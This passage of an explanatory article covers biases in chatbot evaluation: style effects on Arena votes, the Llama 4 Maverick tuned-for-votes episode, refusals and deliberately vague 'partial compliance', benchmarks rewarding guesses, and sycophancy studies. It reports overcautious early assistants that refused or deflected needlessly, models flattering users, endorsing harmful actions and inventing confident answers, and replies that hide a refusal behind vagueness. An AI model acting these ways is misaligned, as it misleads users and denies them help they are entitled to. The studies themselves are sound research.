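When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the method, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, and on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

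Style control removes the advantage of length whether or not the longer answer was better. The researchers give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. They acknowledge that an analysis of existing votes can't separate the two effects, and they hoped to run randomised trials. Style control also doesn't check facts, so a wrong answer that beats a correct one of the same length and format raises its model's score just as a correct answer would.

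Other analyses of Arena votes confirm that style predicts the winner, though not very well. Liu (2026) used 98,000 votes from 2025 to build a formula from eleven simple features, such as word count and bold text, that ignored what the answers meant. Given a random win and a random loss, the formula scored the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between models of nearly equal strength, the figure fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% for a prediction based only on which models were competing.

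Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched is too strong, because 58.5% isn't far above guessing. Two models that are equally good on average can also give answers of different quality to a particular question, and the better answer may well be longer or better organised.

Findeis and colleagues' measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a trait that doesn't help predict the votes. Structured formatting scored 0.17, greater length 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. The figure for correctness is probably too low, because the labelling model agreed with the researchers about which answer was more factually correct in only 64% of cases, compared with 95% for which answer was longer.

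Experts favoured longer answers nearly as much as non-experts did. In MultiPref, a dataset in which both groups judged the same answers, length scored 0.30 to 0.32 with experts and 0.37 with non-experts. Either experts share most of the bias, or the longer answers were often better.

### Cheerful, neutral and insulting replies

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena (then called LMArena), extended style control to emojis and tone. A language model sorted replies into five tones, from "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic and cheerful). Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, and positive replies beat them in 59%.

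Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, but slightly negative replies lost to neutral ones. The researchers attribute this pattern to prompts such as "Roast me" or "Make fun of me", where the user has asked for an insult and a model that deflects tends to lose. If they are right, these replies are the first kind of joke, and the voters chose sensibly. Such prompts could produce the pattern even if they are uncommon, because sarcastic replies are probably rare elsewhere.

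These win rates don't allow for differences in length, formatting or the strength of the models, so the researchers also fitted the style-control formula. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, more than five times the size of any other. Emojis had almost no effect, at −0.004. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, which gave cheerful answers an advantage of about 0.054 over neutral ones. This advantage was 0.088 when the researchers left length and formatting out of the formula, so more than a third of it seems to have come from cheerful answers being longer or more heavily formatted.

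Chen, Chiang and colleagues say that the analysis is observational. For example, a model that fails at a task may sound apologetic or negative, but lose because it failed rather than because of its tone. The formula accounts for how good each model is overall, but not for how good each answer is.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) avoided this problem in *The Decision to Verify* by randomly assigning 199 people either a warm or a neutral chatbot to help them answer six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot was right about three questions and wrong about three. For instance, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, it might correctly name the Champawat tigress or wrongly name the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could look up anything they liked.

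People with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with the neutral one did. Warmth doesn't seem to have worked by discouraging them from checking, which depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as how much they trusted chatbots. This is better evidence of cause than the Arena analysis, but participants only had to decide whether to accept a single answer. A rater also sees a competing answer, which may make the error easier to notice.

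### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company advertised that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. That score put the chat version in second place, according to Goedecke's *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, The Decoder (2025) reported on April 12.

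Arena had responded on April 8, in a statement that Willison also reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules to prevent this confusion from recurring. Under its *Leaderboard Policy*, a model counts as publicly released if, for example, people can reach it through a documented programming interface or a widely accessible service.

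Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions by giving the public one the prompts from the published comparisons and having a language model compare the replies. The experimental version's replies were longer in almost every pair. They were also consistently more enthusiastic and used more bold and italic text. The experimental version was slightly worse at following the output format the user had requested.

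The published accounts of its winning replies mostly describe praise and padding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a reader who found that nearly every reply opened with a compliment on the question, and that replies to simple questions often exceeded 1,000 words. Surge AI, a company that sells human data labelling, gives the example of a user who asked what time it was. The model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, without answering. A chatbot without access to a clock can't know the time, so a one-sentence admission of this would have been better. These accounts contain no clear case of a playful wrong answer beating a correct one.

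Many models have nearly the same score, so a fall of 30 places is smaller than it sounds, as The Decoder pointed out at the time. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can be enough to change the top of a ranking. The two versions of Maverick may also have differed in more than style.

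But the experimental version's success lasted beyond its first few votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes a Bradley-Terry ranking, without style control, of votes from mid-April to late July 2025, all cast after the controversy. The experimental version was still in the top ten. It dropped when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for style and tone.

### Do voters check facts?

Surge AI argues that Arena's voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds and choose the one that looks more impressive. In two of its examples, voters chose a wrong answer that was not a joke. One said that a round 9-inch cake pan was the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch pan, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. The losing answer correctly said that the sizes differed. The other winning answer named the wrong scene for a line in *The Wizard of Oz*.

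Surge AI also examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Taken at face value, this would make the votes no better than coin flips, which would also differ from the company's choices about half the time. That is hard to reconcile with Chiang and colleagues' finding that users agreed with fact-checking experts in 73–83% of cases. However, those experts judged pairs in which one model was much stronger, and votes between evenly matched models should be harder to predict. Surge AI also has a commercial reason to argue that unpaid volunteers make poor judges.

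Length does help on Arena, but Chen, Chiang and colleagues found almost no effect for emojis, which Surge AI lists among the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard. The current site also has some quality control, contrary to the complaint that it has none. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began limiting repeated prompts more strictly in July 2025, which removes about 10% of votes, and in September it began discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters can catch people who vote at random, but not a conscientious voter who believes a false claim about cake pans.

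### Choosing the version that voters like best

Even careful voting can produce a misleading leaderboard if companies choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena comparisons and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many versions and release only the one with the highest score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting models there prompted the study.

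Part of the advantage is luck, because every score has some random error and the highest of many scores is probably too high. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose its highest score benefits from that error.

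The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead predicts a win rate of less than 52%. Arena added that this gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

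New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because of voters' taste. If one of 27 versions wins because its answers are longer and more cheerful, it will keep winning after its release. The versions a company chooses from may differ considerably in score. In Singh and colleagues' second test, two different versions of another Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, though chance may explain some of that gap too. Arena argued that any sizeable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements" and that helping companies find their best model is good. That follows only if the version voters like best is also the best model, and the experimental Maverick is a reason to doubt it.

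Companies can also train their models on data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

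Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit private testing to, for example, three versions at a time. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of versions tested and their scores. Arena instead said it would state openly that every company may test several versions. Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously, Arena has also labelled the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. This guards against a lucky early score, but readers still can't see how many other versions the company tested.

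### The current leaderboard

LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists style control as the default view of Arena's main text leaderboard of October 28, 2026. The code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* still fits a Bradley-Terry model and adds style features as an extension. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for length and formatting, and for each answer's loading time.

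The right correction may depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena returned its leaderboard for search-based answers to the ordinary formula because style affected those votes differently and its researchers wanted to study how. Arena also reports a range of ranks for each model to show the uncertainty in its score.

In November 2025, Arena added a ranking based only on expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. Few of these prompts are likely to ask for a roast, so this ranking should include fewer votes where a joke was the right answer. Arena selects the prompts for their depth and specificity and doesn't test the people who wrote them, so the voters may not be experts.

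## Refusals, vague answers and admissions of ignorance

In the example about cats' eyes, the evasive reply, "Many factors affect how eyes look at night," lost to the correct answer in 70% of votes. Real raters have sometimes favoured evasions more than this, and sometimes less. Crowdworkers at Anthropic rewarded them in 2022, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. Arena users hardly ever choose a refusal over a normal answer.

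Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" It could fail to answer in at least four ways.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | "I can't give medical advice because it could cause harm." |
| Technical refusal | "I can't answer that because I have no access to your prescriptions." |
| Vague reply | "Medicines affect people in different ways, so it is always worth being careful." |
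| Admission of ignorance | "I don't know whether ibuprofen is safe with your tablets. A pharmacist could tell you." |

Both refusals make it clear that the model won't answer. The vague reply doesn't, so a hurried reader may mistake it for an answer. The admission of ignorance doesn't answer the question either, but if it is true, the user learns that they should ask someone else. Raters usually can't tell whether it is true. When the other model gives a correct answer, they can't tell whether this one didn't know or didn't try.

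All four replies would rank well for harmlessness, since none encourages the user to do anything dangerous. But they would probably rank below a clear answer for helpfulness, perhaps even if that answer was wrong. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for the two qualities and found that they can conflict badly. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance at predicting raters' choices in the other.

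### Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons

To collect the harmlessness comparisons, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model, for example by requesting help with a bank robbery. The workers picked the *more* harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. In training, the other reply counted as the better one. This let workers find out how far they could push the model. In early trials, some workers had also found it confusing to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply.

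When workers are asked to choose the more harmful of two replies, they usually don't choose a refusal, because "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful. To score well, a model only has to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. The researchers thought recognising such requests was easier than learning to be helpful.

They would have preferred a model that explained what was wrong with a request and perhaps talked the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". But each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the model mostly learned what to avoid. The data contained little guidance on how to respond well to a harmful request beyond the first exchange.

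Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly solved this by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, blamed the problem on crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They reported that after one objectionable request, the earlier assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They wanted an assistant that would still decline harmful requests but always explain why.

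Their method replaced the human harmlessness comparisons with AI feedback. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful replies. The model wrote a reply, criticised it according to a written principle, and revised it. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The original reply recommends an app, while the revised one advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy and could lead to legal trouble.

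The researchers trained the assistant to imitate its revised replies. A language model then compared pairs of replies to harmful requests, using a written principle to pick the better one. The researchers combined these judgements with human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture, and trained the assistant to score highly on that model. The "constitution" had roughly ten principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

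They also told the crowdworkers who evaluated the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so a refusal no longer beat a harmless explanation. The researchers say this is why an assistant trained on the old harmlessness comparisons didn't have a larger lead in harmlessness over one trained only to be helpful.

Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to those trained on human harmlessness labels. This may be partly because the researchers had trained it to avoid evasion and then told the raters to mark evasive answers down. The result doesn't show that raters would have stopped rewarding refusals if they hadn't been given that instruction.

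### Refusals on Arena

Arena users choose whichever reply they like better, and most of them aren't trying to provoke harm. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 Arena comparisons in which the user sent a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing.

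Pasch separated refusals from "disclaimers", which mention a limitation or an ethical concern but still try to answer. He counted replies that cite a lack of information as technical refusals, so an honest "I don't know" would generally be one.

He counted a tie as neither a win nor a loss, which makes every win rate look low. Even normal answers won only 36% of the time. The last two columns of the table, calculated from his figures, show the win rates with ties left out or counted as half a win.

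| Reply | Win | Loss | Tie | Wins, leaving out ties | Wins, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% | 52% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% | 46% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% | 36% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% | 29% |

Refusals do badly on every measure. Against a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. The size of the penalty depends heavily on how ties are treated, and many of the ties probably came from comparisons in which both models refused.

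Most models refuse too rarely for this to change their leaderboard scores much. Ethical refusals made up less than 3% of the replies. Suppose a model refuses one prompt in ten on ethical grounds and otherwise gives normal answers. If ties count as half a win, refusing lowers its win rate by 23 percentage points on a tenth of its comparisons, or 2.3 points overall. That is about 16 Elo points, which could still affect the rankings when several models have nearly the same score.

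Pasch also found that, after allowing for the replies' length, how closely they matched the prompt, and which models were competing, ethical refusals lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and technical refusals by 21. He suggests that users accept a technical limit as a fact about the system but take an ethical refusal as a judgement about themselves. The difference may also arise because technical refusals are more often justified. If someone asks for today's gold price and neither model can look it up, a model that gives a number has invented it, and some users will realise this.

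Refusals' win rates also varied with their length and their similarity to the prompt. Among ethical refusals, win rates were 9 points higher for each extra standard deviation (a measure of how much replies typically vary) in length, and 1.6 points higher for each extra standard deviation in similarity. Among technical refusals, the same increase in similarity went with a win rate 2.5 points higher, while length had no clear effect. Longer refusals may do better because they give reasons or suggest alternatives, but Pasch measured only their length, so he couldn't separate useful explanations from padding.

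Users were slightly more forgiving when the request was plainly objectionable. OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for content such as violence, hate and illegal activity, flagged 30% of the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals. Refusals of these prompts won 11% of votes and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for refusals of the other prompts. But refusals of flagged prompts also tied more often, perhaps because the other model had refused too, and this may explain part of the difference.

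The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users often had good reason to vote against refusals of such requests. But someone who wants help with a crime will also vote against a refusal, and the leaderboard counts that vote the same way, even though it isn't evidence that the model should have helped.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still give ethical reasons for most of their refusals of harmful requests. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the models fully or partly complied 21% of the time. Most refusals were explicit and many criticised the request, though the models often offered or provided a safer alternative. The researchers also separated refusals that cite the company's rules from those that call the request wrong,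 which Pasch did not do. They did not collect votes, so their study can't show which kind of refusal users dislike more.

Refusals may affect which models people use as well as how they vote. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) fitted a discrete-choice model to LMArena data. This kind of model uses people's choices to estimate how much they value different features of the options. Theirs covered both whether people send a risky prompt and which answer they choose, given that an AI model might refuse.

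Proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, so weaker open-source models could compete for users who sent risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could increase the proprietary models' market share.

### AI judges and users disagree about ethical refusals

In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena comparisons to two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of GPT-4o's judgements and 27% of Llama's, compared with 8% of users' votes.

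These figures exaggerate the difference because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. For ethical refusals, ties made up 19% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 15% of Llama's, compared with 41% of users' verdicts. Leaving out the ties gives a fairer comparison.

| Share of decisive judgements won by | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |

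The AI judges were still more than twice as likely as users to favour an ethical refusal, but they treated technical refusals much as users did. If the judges simply preferred cautious or impersonal replies, they would presumably have favoured both kinds of refusal. Pasch thinks they favour ethical refusals because their developers trained them to treat these as responsible. He doesn't say whether the users or the judges are right.

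The choice of judge therefore matters to developers. A model that often refuses on ethical grounds would rank higher if GPT-4o compared the answers than if Arena users compared the same ones.

### Vague replies that look like answers

Pasch's classifier detects refusals and disclaimers, so it would probably count a vague reply with neither as a normal answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested such replies more directly. They had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

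The researchers chose 20 requests that could be innocent or harmful depending on the user's motive. For example, someone who asks for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Participants imagined an assigned motive, read the request, and rated the chatbot's reply.

GPT-4o wrote five replies to each request: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that pointed to safer information, a complete answer, and what the researchers called "partial compliance". A partial compliance reply seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous or incomplete, and it contains no explicit refusal.

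Participants rated the complete answer highest, whatever the user's motive, and partial compliance second. Compared with a complete answer, partial compliance lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. These ratings included transparency, meaning how open the chatbot seemed about its decision, so participants found a reply that hid its refusal more open than one that announced it. The flat refusal may have seemed less open because it gave no reason.

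Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to refuse without frustrating people. This is reasonable for a request that might be dangerous, but the same result would be worrying for an ordinary factual question, because a chatbot that couldn't answer would get better ratings for a few vague sentences than for openly declining.

The experiment doesn't settle how vague replies would do in votes on factual questions. Participants rated one reply at a time, and a vague reply might look much worse beside a specific answer to the same request. The vague replies also contained general information on the topic, which some participants may have found useful. Because participants were imagining a motive, they may also have cared less about getting an answer than someone who needed one.

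The researchers also scored the replies with five widely used reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Training a chatbot with these reward models would probably produce fewer such vague replies, although users preferred them to open refusals. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why chatbots seldom use partial compliance.

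### Hedged answers

A chatbot can also give an answer and admit it is unsure. Pasch's technical disclaimers are close to this. When a user asks for Real Madrid's weekend lineup, the chatbot might say it can't predict the team for certain and then suggest a likely one based on past matches.

Replies with a disclaimer won 25% of their comparisons with normal answers. If the two were equally attractive, each would win roughly a third and the rest would be ties. After adjustment for length and the strength of the models, the disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, much less than a refusal did. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave cautious texts low marks, and Movva and colleagues found that uncertain or deflecting replies lost votes in Anthropic's data.

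Raters can be right to mark down a hedge. "Paris is the capital of France, but I can't be certain" is a worse answer than "Paris". But nobody outside Real Madrid can be sure of the team's lineup, so a user who prefers an unqualified prediction of it is rewarding false confidence. The votes include both cases, and probably also answers that begin with a stock phrase such as "As an AI language model". To find out whether raters punish *justified* doubt, researchers would need to know how likely each answer was to be right.

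### Why guessing pays on graded tests

Many tests of language models also discourage them from admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students in an exam. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a student who is unsure should guess, because guessing can only raise the score. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know".

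Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" reply containing false statements.

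A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

If p equals t, the two terms cancel and the guess earns 0 on average, the same as "I don't know". If p is higher than t, guessing pays, and if it is lower, the model does better to abstain. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 points and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

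Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and both answer 60 of the questions correctly. For the remaining 40, one model responds "I don't know" each time, while the other guesses and gets 8 right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Careful model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 68 |
| 1 point | 60 | 36 |
| 3 points | 60 | −28 |

Without a penalty, the bold model scores higher even though it has made 32 false statements and the careful one has made none. Kalai and colleagues argue that extra tests for false statements won't solve this while the best-known benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They want those benchmarks to add penalties and state the threshold in the instructions. In May 2026, *Nature* published a version of this argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

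Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme simplifies real conversation in two ways. It treats all errors as equally bad, although a wrong birthday usually matters less than a wrong drug dose. It also sorts replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", which leaves out hedges, clarifying questions and answers that omit a doubtful detail.

Rewarding models for abstaining can work in training, at least where a computer can check the answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models earned a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

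### From test scores to votes

Kalai and colleagues' argument depends on a marking scheme with an answer key, which voters don't have. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the argument to reward models and claims that training will push a chatbot towards detailed fabrications if the reward model scores length and confidence above accuracy. Whether votes produce such a reward model depends on how raters treat wrong answers.

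Human votes could discourage wrong answers better than a test that doesn't penalise them. Such a test gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", whereas a rater who recognises the error can vote for "I don't know". But a rater who misses the error may vote for the wrong answer, which would have scored 0 on the test.

Suppose raters prefer an answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time if they notice no error in it, and 20% of the time if they know it is wrong. These numbers are invented. Let p again be the probability that a guess is right, and let d be the share of wrong guesses that raters recognise. Then

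P(guess beats "I don't know") = 0.9 − 0.7 × (1 − p) × d

A guess with a 20% chance of being right would win only 34% of votes against an admission of ignorance if raters recognised every error, but 76% if they recognised a quarter of the errors. The two replies would draw level if raters recognised about 71% of the errors. If raters caught only about one in eleven, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did with assertive texts, the guess would win about 85% of votes.

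When people vote on answers, the penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the raters know. A test designer can raise the penalty by changing a number in the marking scheme, but a developer who relies on votes needs raters who recognise more errors or more strongly dislike the ones they recognise.

Bai and colleagues found this mistake in a reward model they tested on pairs of replies that researchers had written and ranked beforehand. In one pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better reply says, "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer," and suggests a Google search. The worse one explains the Electoral College fluently but says it has 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. The actual numbers are 538 and 270. The reward model scored the fluent explanation much higher.

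The reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs, each of which contained an admission of ignorance and a polished but misleading answer. The researchers caution that they trained the reward model only on replies written by language models, so the human-written answers may have been unusually likely to fool it. The honest reply about the election was also poor, since almost any chatbot could have explained the basics correctly.

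## Agreement and flattery

People sometimes ask a chatbot to confirm something false, such as "Cats' eyes glow because they make their own light, don't they?" The chatbot has to disagree with the user to answer correctly.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or sound judgement. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy: if the user had suggested that something behind the retina reflects the light, "Yes, exactly" would be a good reply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement" as sycophancy, where the chatbot should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said.

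### Agreeing with a claim and approving of a person

Most research has dealt with agreement on facts. When Sharma and colleagues tested assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the assistants admitted to mistakes they had not made, repeated users' errors and gave biased feedback. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a study that used mathematical and medical questions and defined "regressive" sycophancy as conforming to a user's false belief. Anyone who can look up the correct answer can recognise this kind of sycophancy.

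Approval of a user's conduct is harder to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of users' actions, views or self-image. It can occur even when the chatbot disagrees with what the user said. For example, a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user by contradicting them.

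### Two reasons to reward agreement

A rater might prefer a sycophantic reply because it feels supportive. People like to hear that they are right, and some raters may like to see a stranger treated kindly. Raters might choose such a reply even if they suspect it isn't true.

A rater might also share the user's mistaken belief. Someone who thinks cats' eyes produce light will think the sycophantic reply is the correct one. This rater is trying to reward accuracy and would probably vote differently after reading a reliable source, but a rater who wanted support might not.

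Users who vote on replies to their own prompts could favour a wrong answer both because it flatters them and because it agrees with a false belief they hold. A paid rater who reads someone else's conversation has less reason to feel flattered, but may hold the same false belief.

### An experiment with 266 false beliefs

In their regression on Anthropic's comparisons, Sharma and colleagues had already found that raters favoured replies that matched the user's views. To see what happens when the user is wrong, they collected 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, and about 50 from a podcast on health fads. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them.

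The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2 whether each was true and recording the probability it gave to "true". The easiest level includes "climate change is a hoax", and the hardest includes the beliefs that every cell has a nucleus and that a catalyst changes the products of a reaction. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions a probability below 1%, so many of the levels are separated by only tiny differences in probability.

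In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- an explained correction, which also gave reasons
- a sycophantic reply, which argued persuasively that the user was right

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

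The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement than it looks, because the bare correction was one short sentence and the reply it was compared with was a paragraph of argument. A reward model that gives higher scores to detailed answers might have chosen the paragraph whichever side it took. Comparing "I don't think that's right" with "Yes, I think that's right" would have been a better test. The 45% figure is more informative because both replies gave reasons.

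The researchers then showed crowdworkers the sycophantic reply and the explained correction and asked which was better. Five people judged each pair, which gave 1,330 choices in total. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions of each reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They don't seem to have selected the corrections this way. The experiment is a useful test of how raters would cope with a very capable sycophantic model, which was its aim, but it can't show how often raters fall for the sycophantic replies that chatbots ordinarily write.

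The researchers also told the crowdworkers not to look anything up. This simulates questions beyond a rater's knowledge, but raters who can search the web should do better if they take the time.

Finally, the crowdworkers were not the users who held the beliefs, so a reply that told the user they were right did not flatter the person rating it. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether raters recognise a persuasive falsehood, and provides little evidence about whether people reward replies that make them feel good. The researchers expected outsiders to judge more reliably than the believers themselves.

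Some of the "misconceptions" are also debatable. The hardest level includes the claims that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking and that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the statements may be true, so raters who rejected a correction may occasionally have been right. This seems most likely at the hardest level, where the raters did worst.

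The researchers also combined the five choices for each pair by majority vote. This helps only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. When most people share a false belief, collecting more votes makes the wrong result more likely. If five raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the correction, the majority chooses it 68% of the time, but this falls to 32% if each has a 40% chance.

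### How often chatbots approve of users' conduct

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

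On average, the models sided with the Reddit authors in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. One author had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. Reddit users judged that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the author's intention to clean up "commendable".

The study's best-known finding is that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated this as a relative increase, but it is a difference in percentage points. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the study's preprint, reports that in response to requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models 77–94% of the time, with an average of 87%. The difference is 48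 percentage points, so the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

The figure of 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results for the three sets of prompts. If so, only the first result compares the models with a human rate that was not fixed in advance. The researchers chose Reddit posts where the community had condemned the posters, so the human rate for that set had to be zero, and the harmful statements came without human replies.

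These rates also leave out the majority of replies, which neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The next table, calculated from the preprint's counts for the advice requests, includes them.

| Who gave the advice | Clearly approved | Clearly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 models together | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |

The models approved about twice as often as people did, but still not very often. The more striking difference is that the models hardly ever told users they were wrong. The human advice came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists, and the people who wrote it may be blunter than most people would be with a friend.

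### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

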